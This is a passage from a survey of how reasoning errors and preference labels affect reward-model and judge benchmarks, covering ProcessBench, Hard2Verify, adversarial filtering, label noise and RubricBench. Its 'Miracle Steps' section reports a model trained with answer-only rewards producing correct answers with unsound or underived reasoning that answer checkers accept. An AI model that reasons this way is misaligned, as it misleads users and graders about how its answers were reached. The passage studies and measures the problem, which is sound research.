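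*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) suggests that many errors behind correct answers do little damage. It examines 24 reasoning traces that contain an error but reach the right answer. In eight, the error occurred in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model gave a bad reason for its correct answer about whether a certain frequency in a model of a violin rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge.

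How much an error matters also depends on the task. A mistake that the model later corrects is harmless if the user wants only a number, but a wrong side claim may deserve a penalty if the user wants a proof. A benchmark that treated all 24 traces as equally flawed would contain many pairs whose labels a careful evaluator could disagree with.

Larger counts rely on language models to find the errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. For a model that solved 80% of the problems, the panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per correct solution and 4.86 per incorrect one. The gap was proportionally larger for defects that the panel considered fatal, which averaged 0.17 per correct solution and 2.31 per incorrect one. The flags are clearly related to quality, but an average of about one doesn't mean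 that nearly every correct solution has a defect, because a few solutions could account for many of the flags.

Some of the flags are probably also false alarms. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had an expert review 15 steps that a judge model had flagged in correct answers, and only 7 were real errors. Even with a separate arithmetic check, the judge found just 36% of the faulty steps in the expert study. A benchmark builder who used such a judge to label pairs with identical answers would mark some sound responses as rejected and pass many flawed ones.

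Whether a solution counts as flawed also depends on how the benchmark builder combines step scores. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives each step a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and calls a trace flawed if its average is below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9 and counts as sound, even if that step invalidates the argument. Zheng and colleagues would call both solutions erroneous.

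### Miracle Steps

Mang and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) study how a model reaches the right answer without a valid derivation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Four annotators then examined solutions in which the model's answer was correct but its reasoning was unsound, and sorted the faults into six groups. The examples below are based on theirs, with some details added.

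| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when x happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | writing x = 1003 after some confused algebra, with no derivation | 21 |
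| Unverified assumptions | assuming that the largest triangle in a circle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

One solution contains three of these faults. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes the correct one, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1. When it tries to rule out other solutions, it confuses applying f twice with squaring, which would give n² instead of n. An answer checker still awards full marks because the final answer is correct.

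To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer each problem without writing any steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model evidently had some way to reach the answers without deriving them. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many of them, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

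Stronger models have the same problem, at least on questions chosen to provoke it. The team selected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once but never with sound reasoning. On these questions, the leading models' reasoning was unsound in 4 of the 29 solutions counted for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates don't measure how the models do on ordinary questions, where unsound solutions are presumably much rarer.

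A rubric for the particular problem makes the faults easier to detect. Mang and colleagues trained a small model to score solutions against such rubrics, and it reached an F1 score of 0.69. A *process reward model*, which scores individual steps as well as the whole response, reached 0.38, and a language model given a general description of the six faults reached 0.55. Part of the small model's advantage may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model that wrote the rubrics and the example scores.

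Using the rubric-based model as the reward in training reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer derivations with more room for small slips. A benchmark that counted every faulty step equally would understate this improvement.

### Finding the faulty step

In ProcessBench, a model must identify the earliest faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark ignores later steps because it is debatable whether they count as correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give a wrong result. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model can't do well by accepting every solution. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via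 Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones that strong models make naturally. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 780 steps as incorrect. They failed any step that lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake, and one failed step made the whole solution incorrect. Under this standard, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions passed.

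The table shows how well some models graded the steps and located the first error. Balanced accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers, so it drops sharply if either is low.

| Model checking the solutions | All steps, balanced accuracy | All steps, balanced F1 | First error, balanced F1 |
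|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |

GPT-4.1's two step-level scores are the mean (56.2) and harmonic mean (24.7) of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps, so one accuracy must be about 98% and the other about 14%. Pandit and colleagues report that weak checkers mark nearly every step as correct, so GPT-4.1 must have accepted almost all of the correct steps and caught about one in seven of the incorrect ones. A judge like that would find no errors in either response in most pairs and would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as style.

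Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in this benchmark. Pandit and colleagues point out that such models often learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is valid. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but gives the right answer. Later work, such as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), uses the benchmark to test proof checkers.

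### Where the error is and how long the response is

An error may also be harder to find in a long response. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators on responses that often exceed 1,000 tokens. Its reasoning part pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with an average length of about 6,000 tokens per response. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct solution in 90.2% of these pairs, while most reward models that output only a score were right about 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning a judge can write before its verdict. Gemini lost this advantage when it had to score each solution separately instead of comparing the two. Its accuracy fell to 64.9%, partly because ties counted as mistakes.

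To separate the effects of length and position, the team planted errors in otherwise identical responses. Gemini wrote responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into each rejected response. They put a similar but true or harmless passage in the same place in the chosen response, so that an evaluator couldn't succeed just by noticing an interruption. The number of possible positions rose with length, from one at 1,000 tokens to eight at 8,000. That makes 36 positions per prompt and 3,600 pairs for each type of error, which matches the reported total of 7,200 if each pair contains a single error.

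GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive to length but detected errors best near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to focus on later text because the paired inputs in its training start with the same prompt and differ only afterwards.

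The test used only two evaluators, so other judges may not behave like GPT-4o, and other reward models may not behave like Skywork's. It also left out reasoning prompts, because an inserted error would break the logic of a derivation, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to faulty steps. Errors in Hard2Verify tend to appear in the middle of a solution, which is where GPT-4o did worst on planted errors. But unlike a false date in the middle of an essay, the bad formula in the cosine solution changes every line after it. A judge that misses the formula can still notice that cos 28° is positive and cos 208° is negative.

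## Selecting pairs that models get wrong, and checking the labels

A long prompt, a polished layout or a buried error makes a pair more likely to be hard, but the only way to be sure is to test some evaluators on it. In *adversarial filtering*, builders do this during selection by running a set of models on a large pool of pairs and keeping the ones the models get wrong. Builders don't need a theory of what makes a pair hard, so the filter can find difficulties that nobody thought to look for. But it also keeps pairs with wrong labels, because a model that correctly picks the better response is marked wrong if the label names the worse one.

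### Pairs that a whole panel fails

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) kept only comparisons about images that four small vision-language models all judged incorrectly. In a typical pair, one response describes something that isn't in the picture. The pairs came from five existing preference datasets. Three of the models were from the LLaVA family, with 7 billion parameters each, and one was from the Qwen family. Each model judged every pair three times with the responses in random order, and its majority verdict counted. This filtering left 3,785 pairs.

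Li and colleagues chose small models deliberately. They argue that a benchmark built from the failures of the best current models would soon be out of date and reflect those models' quirks, whereas a mistake that several small models share probably has a more general cause. Their results partly support this. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 50.8% on the filtered pairs about general requests and 72.5% on those about invented image details.

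Three of the researchers then examined every pair the filter had selected, and two more reviewed the pairs that were left. They dropped pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both responses were wrong, and pairs in which both were right and differed only in style. They also dropped pairs with poor images or questions that needed more than graduate-level knowledge. These checks removed about three quarters of the pairs, leaving 932. The paper doesn't report how many of the discarded pairs had wrong labels. *VLRMBench* (2025), another vision-language benchmark, also filters first, using a small model to select for quality and difficulty before people correct errors by hand.

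In the finished VL-RewardBench, which also includes 318 unfiltered reasoning pairs, the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses centres on zero. Always picking the shorter response would therefore help little, whereas it would help more on a benchmark that selects for long rejected responses.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

To select pairs that a model gets wrong, a benchmark builder must first label every pair in the pool. Selecting pairs on which two reward models disagree takes less labelling, because the builder only has to label the pairs selected. If one response in such a pair really is better, one of the models must be wrong, and the label shows which.

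Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, apply this idea to ten reward models. A competition runs as follows:

1. The team takes prompts from six existing tests of language models, covering school mathematics, coding, general knowledge and similar subjects. A language model rewrites them into more varied and complex versions, so that reward models are less likely to have seen them in training.
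2. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, write a response.
3. All ten reward models score every response. Their scales differ, so the team rescales each model's scores to run from 0 for its lowest score to 1 for its highest.
4. For every two reward models, the team finds the ten response pairs on which their preferences differ most. Ten models form 45 combinations, which gives 450 response pairs.
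5. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper calls the oracle, says which response is better. It may not declare a tie.
6. If exactly one of the two reward models agrees with the oracle, it wins that comparison. A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

Write r̃ for a rescaled reward. For reward models A and B and responses y₁ and y₂, the disagreement in step 4 is

$$D_{AB} = \Big|\big[\tilde r_A(y_1) - \tilde r_A(y_2)\big] - \big[\tilde r_B(y_1) - \tilde r_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

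Suppose model A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.2, and model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6. A's gap is 0.7 and B's is −0.3, so the disagreement is 1.0. The formula can also pick a pair on which both models favor the same response but by very different gaps, such as 0.8 and 0.05. Neither model can outscore the other on such a pair, because both agree with the oracle or both disagree. Such pairs seem to have been rare, because the ten models' rates of agreement with the oracle average 49.9%, and they would average exactly 50% if the two models favored different responses on every selected pair.

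| Reward model | Rank | Agreement with the oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 48.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9 |

The percentages are relative to the other models tested. A rate of 24.9% means that the model was usually wrong when it strongly disagreed with one of the other nine, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would be right on ordinary pairs.

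The method saves a lot of labelling, since the oracle judged only 450 of the 10,000 possible response pairs from the 1,000 prompts. The ranking barely changed when the team repeated the procedure with different prompts and response writers, or when they used between five and 100 pairs for each combination of two reward models. Rankings based on ten random pairs per combination varied much more, because two reward models agree on most random pairs, which therefore provide little evidence of which model is better. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and twenty reward models would need 190.

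The ranking differs considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, and all three Skywork-Reward-V2 models are in the bottom four. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well such models handle unfamiliar prompts. Their examples suggest another possible reason. One prompt asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and mention the 1958 Disney film that spread it. The oracle ranks the more comprehensive response higher, a Skywork model ranks the shorter one higher, and the paper counts this as a bias toward short answers. A reward model that has learned to ignore length could lose many comparisons like this to one that rewards length.

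The rescaling may also favour some models. If model B gives one response an extremely low score, all of B's other rescaled scores are close to 1 and the gaps between them are tiny. The largest disagreements between A and B will then be the pairs where A's score gap is largest and B's is close to zero, which makes the test much easier for A.

To check Claude's labels as the oracle, Luo and colleagues had two other language models and three researchers judge 200 of the selected pairs, with the researchers deciding by majority vote. Claude agreed with the researchers on 94.5% of pairs, and the other two models on 92.5% and 93.0%. This is high for preference data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites 81 to 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, though individual judgements vary more than majority votes do. The pairs that divide reward models most are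 apparently fairly easy for people and strong judges. They expose reward models that make large mistakes, but might not show which of two strong judges is better.

### Models used as filters lose ground

Adversarial filtering lowers the scores of the models used in the filter more than those of other models. Suppose judges A and B are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs and their mistakes are independent. If a builder keeps only the 200 pairs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the new benchmark and B still scores 80%, although they were equally accurate on the original pairs. Real models share many mistakes, so B's score would fall too, but not as far as A's.

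*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on older language tasks. The researchers used AFLite, a method in which a filter model turns each example into a list of numbers and many simple classifiers predict the answer from those numbers. AFLite removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The researchers used 18 filter models on four datasets, then tested all 18 on each filtered set.

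Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used to filter the examples, and none rose. The weakest model was already last, so it could not fall. The rest of the ranking also became unstable. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing among the three possible answers gives 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the order.

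VL-RewardBench allows a rough check on preference pairs, because the small models filtered two of its parts but not the third:

| Evaluator | General requests, filtered (%) | Invented details, filtered (%) | Reasoning, unfiltered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, in the panel | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, larger relative | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
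| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

Qwen2-VL-7B is 22 points behind InternVL2-8B on the filtered pairs about invented details but only 8 points behind on the unfiltered ones. Qwen2-VL-72B also trails the much smaller InternVL2-8B on invented details, though the two are almost level on reasoning. Filtering that penalized the filter model and its family would produce both gaps. But Phi-3.5-Vision, which had no part in the filtering, does nearly as badly as Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may come from weakness at this kind of question rather than from the filtering.

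Qwen2-VL-7B is right on about 22% of the 932 filtered pairs in the final test, although it got all of them wrong during selection. Li and colleagues used the majority of three verdicts for the filter and of five for the final test. Some of the original failures were evidently due to chance, and a benchmark builder who ran each model only once would collect more such failures.

Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different filter models would spread the penalty more evenly, though it would take more compute. They also advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models used to filter it. Readers can't be sure of following that advice with RubricBench, because Zhang and colleagues don't name the judges used in its process filter.

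### How wrong labels accumulate

Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, of which 50 have the wrong label, and a judge finds the truly better response 90% of the time. The builder keeps every pair where the judge disagrees with the label.

- Of the 950 correctly labelled pairs, the judge gets 10% wrong, so 95 stay in.
- Of the 50 mislabelled pairs, the judge finds the better response in 90%. Each of these verdicts contradicts the label, so 45 stay in.

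The new benchmark has 140 pairs, 45 of them mislabelled. *Label noise*, the share of pairs with an unreliable label, has risen from 5% to 32%. If n is the original share of wrong labels and q is the judge's accuracy, the new share is

$$n' = \frac{nq}{nq + (1-n)(1-q)}$$

A better judge makes things worse, because it produces fewer real failures and still finds nearly all the wrong labels.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | Correctly labelled pairs kept | Mislabelled pairs kept | Mislabelled share (%) |
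|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 380 | 30 | 7 |
| 80 | 190 | 40 | 17 |
| 90 | 95 | 45 | 32 |
| 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 98 | 19 | 49 | 72 |

Choosing pairs whose rejected response is longer also raises label noise, but only slightly. It keeps the pairs where a weak judge that always picks the longer response disagrees with the label. If that judge picks the better response 60% of the time, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 7%.

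A panel can make the problem much worse. Two judges with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would both fail about 10 correctly labelled pairs and 41 mislabelled ones, so four fifths of the benchmark would be mislabelled. With four independent judges at 60% accuracy, the share would be 21%, which is another reason to use small models as filters. These figures assume that all correctly labelled pairs are equally hard. If some of them mislead almost every judge, as an adversarial builder hopes, the panel will keep those too, and the mislabelled share will be lower.

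Label errors this frequent bring judges' scores closer together. On the 140 pairs, a perfect evaluator would agree with only 95 labels and score 68%. If a new judge's mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would score 64% with a true accuracy of 90% and 54% with a true accuracy of 60%, so a real difference of 30 points would shrink to about 11.

Five people labelled each example in two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered. The stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed on the examples that remained. The team couldn't say whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They found the same pattern with every filter model, so they don't expect a mixed panel of filter models to remove it.

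The clearest measurement of how labelling errors affect a hard benchmark comes from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to misclassify. For the five most accurate models, 42–48% of errors were on images the audit flagged as mislabelled. In a sample of 598 images, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0% when the auditors accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones. The figures could be quite different for preference labels, because they are less clear-cut than object labels.

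### Audits of preference labels

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for wrong labels in preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the same table of answers. The audit uses these estimates to flag suspicious items. On inspection, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled or subjective.

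The paper traces some errors to source datasets whose labels later benchmarks copied unchanged. RubricBench may have inherited errors in the same way. The audit also found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. That model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. On a hard set with wrong labels, it would gain points for reproducing the errors.

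The result of an audit depends heavily on who judges the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines the test portion of HH-RLHF, an early collection of human preferences, and flags 450 of its 8,552 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of them as label errors. At least two of three language models from different companies confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong.

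### How often people agree on close pairs

The more similar two responses are in quality, the less often people agree on which is better. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for written and spoken responses, gives the most detailed figures. Eight to ten people rated each pair, and the paper sorts 100 text pairs into five equal groups by how strongly the full panel preferred the winner. The last column shows the average number of raters needed for the result to match the full panel's and stay the same as more raters are added.

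| Text pairs | One rater picks the panel's winner (%) | Raters needed for a stable result |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fifth | 49 | 3.33 |
| Second | 56 | 3.12 |
| Middle | 59 | 2.88 |
| Fourth | 64 | 2.98 |
| Clearest fifth | 78 | 1.98 |

When two responses are closest in quality, a single rater's label is no better than chance. Datasets with one label per pair probably contain many such labels, and a filter that keeps the pairs models get wrong will select them.

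People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of pairs where they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% where they had rated it "slightly better". The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 75 repeated judgements, but the team considered the "slightly better" labels too unreliable and left them out of its tests.

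Other evidence also suggests that people agree more when the options differ clearly in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports around 80% agreement on the easiest summary comparisons, between a human-written summary and a rather random one from a basic model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement among experts rose substantially when they compared three systems of clearly different quality instead of six, several of which were close in quality.

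Pairs that are hard for models need not be hard for people. Experts agreed on nearly all of LLMBar's labels, although its adversarial pairs mislead many model judges. The three researchers who checked Luo and colleagues' competition also agreed closely with the oracle. When people largely agree on a pair that models get wrong, that is good evidence that the pair exposes a real weakness in the models. Low agreement could mean that the difference is subtle or doesn't exist.

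### What better labels cost

The most reliable labels come from prompts with verifiable answers, such as those in JudgeBench and the correctness half of PPE. If a model's choice contradicts a correct reference answer, the model is wrong, so keeping only the pairs that models get wrong does little harm. However, requiring verifiable answers rules out many prompts, such as a request to explain blockchain to someone's grandparents, because no program can check whether the explanation suits them.

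Several annotators can label each remaining pair. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with three annotators and 90% with five. Adding annotators doesn't help if each is right only half the time, as on the closest pairs above.

Checking labels takes many hours. For *VL-RewardBench*, a pair took about 65 seconds, so one pass over the 3,785 filtered pairs would take roughly 68 hours. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups independently judge whether research reports and coding sessions met particular requirements, then rechecked every disagreement. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the 2,458 labels, and the work took about 500 hours in total, or about 12 minutes per label. Before labelling, the team removed about 6% of the requirements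 as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

A tie category lets annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and the benchmark builder can then drop the pair. But annotators vary widely in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' aesthetic judgements, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, so some of the pairs they marked as ties probably did differ in quality. Dropping every tie would remove some of the subtle pairs that a hard benchmark needs.

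Re-annotating after filtering is usually most efficient, because people have to check only the pairs that survived, which in the worked example means 140 instead of 1,000. Suppose new annotators are right 90% of the time, independently of the judge, and the builder drops every pair on which they contradict the label. On average, that leaves 85.5 correctly labelled pairs and 4.5 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 32% back to 5%. If the annotators are right only 70% of the time, which is more realistic for close pairs, 17% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, they will throw out the correctly labelled pairs that the judge got wrong.

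Some builders use models for this check. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark of how well evaluators compare the step-by-step work of AI agents. It defines a hard pair as one whose responses' median scores from three judge models differ by one point on a five-point scale. Another round of model judging then compares the two responses directly, and the pair stays only if the result matches the scores. Two people then audited a sample. The model check is cheap and removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes any pair that misleads the checking judge.

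### RubricBench's check on 100 pairs

The 92% agreement with RubricBench's labels mentioned earlier comes from a test with two sets of rubrics. Zhang and colleagues had two people with experience in evaluating language models judge the 100 pairs twice, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics that Gemini had generated. Gemini also judged the pairs with both sets. The table shows how often the choices matched the recorded labels in each case.

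| Evaluator | Human rubrics (%) | Generated rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

Replacing the human rubrics with generated ones lowered people's scores by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. This supports the paper's main claim, that poor rubrics do more harm than poor judgement in applying them.

The 92% also sets a rough limit on label noise. If the annotators' mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, no more than about 8% of the 100 labels could be wrong, because even perfect annotators would disagree with every wrong label. With a sample this small, the figure for the whole benchmark could be as high as 15%. That is still far below the 32% in the worked example, so most RubricBench labels seem defensible.

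The 92% match with human rubrics is weaker evidence for the labels than an independent re-annotation would be. With poor generated rubrics, people matched only 61% of the labels, so they evidently followed the rubric even when it led them away from the label. With the human rubrics, they were presumably also reporting which response fit the rubric better. The 92% therefore mainly shows that the rubrics and the labels agree. That agreement is informative because the rubric writers hadn't seen the responses, but both can still differ from what some users want, as in the savings question with no interest rate.

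Zhang and colleagues did not have people judge the pairs without a rubric. Such a test would show how many of the labels people reach unaided, and whether the pairs are hard for people or only for models. It would take about 20 hours, even at the 12 minutes per label that Peng and colleagues needed for much longer texts.

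## What scores on hard comparisons show

In RubricBench's main experiment, Zhang and colleagues test the same judges under three conditions. In the first, a judge gives a verdict with no rubric and no written reasoning. In the second, it writes its own rubric from the prompt and applies it. In the third, it applies the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
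| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges score 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Human rubrics also remove most of the differences between judges. With them, every judge except GPT-4o-mini scores between 82% and 86%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the lowest score without a rubric, has the second highest.

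A few human criteria produce much of the gain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from each human rubric. Generating more rubrics doesn't have the same effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and asking the judges to revise their rubrics made almost no difference.

The generated rubrics are often long, so their problem is what they contain. Across the five automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these items hallucinated, which is too strong, since a sensible criterion that the human writers left out would also count. But irrelevant items can outvote the relevant ones. The damage is greatest on the safety pairs, where judges with generated rubrics score between 25% and 39%, and judges with human rubrics between 89%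 and 95%. According to Zhang and colleagues, models rarely think to require a refusal. (There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a gap this wide can't be due to chance.)

### How a judge can score below 50%

Random guessing would score about 50% on RubricBench, with a standard error of 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, more than seven standard errors lower. Reversing all its verdicts would give 61.2%, higher than any judge in the table scored without a human rubric. Something in the responses must be drawing the judge to the wrong one, as with the reward models that scored below 50% on other hard sets.

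The selection of pairs makes this possible. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the better response also looks better, and 35% of the time when the worse response looks better. The shares below are invented:

| Type of pair | Ordinary prompts (%) | Filtered benchmark (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response looks better | 80 | 10 | 85 |
| Worse response looks better | 20 | 90 | 35 |
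| Judge's overall accuracy | 75 | 40 | |

The same judge scores 75% on ordinary prompts and 40% on RubricBench. Reversing its verdicts would raise its RubricBench score by 20 points but lower its score on ordinary prompts by 50. A RubricBench score therefore doesn't estimate how often a judge is right in normal use. To convert the score into such an estimate, we would need to know how common each type of pair is in the benchmark and in normal use.

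The score also depends heavily on the judge's prompt. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark with a prompt that asked for thorough reasoning before the verdict and told the judge to ignore the responses' length and order. It scored 56.1%, almost 16 points more than in the original results. GPT-OSS-120B rose only from 52.0% to 55.2%. So at least one of the below-chance scores in the first table reflects a bare prompt as much as the model's judgement.

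In the original results, every judge did better with its own rubric than with none. But when Sun and colleagues used their longer prompt for the no-rubric condition, five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. GPT-4o-mini did four points worse with its rubric. These results cast doubt on the benefit of self-generated rubrics. Some of the gain in the first table probably came from having the judge write anything before deciding.

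Self-generated rubrics can lower accuracy on other benchmarks. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote a rubric first. They used a language model to classify a sample of the failures, and it attributed 34% to missing criteria and 24% to misaligned or overly rigid criteria.

### Competent judging with the wrong criteria

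Two RubricBench examples show how a rubric can lead a judge to the wrong response even if the judge applies it faithfully. In the first, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases", which no short program could do. One response offers a partial converter and claims it is complete. The other explains that full coverage isn't realistic and handles a defined subset.

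The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge the limit, say which queries it supports and implement those. The generated rubric requires a specific parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned, and also requires the response to handle "all the cases". The honest response fails that last requirement and the misleading one appears to meet it, so the generated rubric ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the human rubric.

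The second example is the savings question described earlier, which gives no interest rate. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is valid for the assumed rate. The response that makes up a rate of 3% passes, and the one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number.

In both cases, a more careful judge would check each item accurately but still reach the same wrong verdict, with more confidence. This may be why stronger models gain so little from their own rubrics. A model that misses the flaw in a request when judging responses will probably also miss it when writing the criteria.

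Human rubrics don't remove every error. In one pair, the rubric requires a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL) and a screenplay format. One response is a screenplay about an invented player. The other names a real player but isn't a screenplay and doesn't present him as an NFL quarterback. The judge misused the rubric by counting the items each response satisfied, although both requirements were essential under the rubric. In another pair, about drinking water, the rubric couldn't separate the responses because both satisfied every item, so the judge had to use a criterion of its own.

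The SQL prompt appears again in the paper's list of errors that judges make with human rubrics. There, the judge chooses response B, whose code compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake. In the first account, B was the honest response and the correct choice. The two accounts may describe different response pairs for the same prompt. If they describe the same pair, Zhang and colleagues count the same choice as both right and wrong, which would suggest that even the examples they showcase are open to dispute.

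### Learning criteria from pairs near the boundary

Sun and colleagues try to close the gap without human rubrics. They argue that models write general criteria for good responses, such as clarity and completeness, but a judge needs criteria that distinguish between two closely matched responses. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), learns these distinguishing criteria from labelled pairs and stores them in a bank for use on new prompts.

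1. A language model sees a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, and proposes two to six criteria that the chosen response meets better. The criteria from all training pairs go into the bank, minus near-duplicates.
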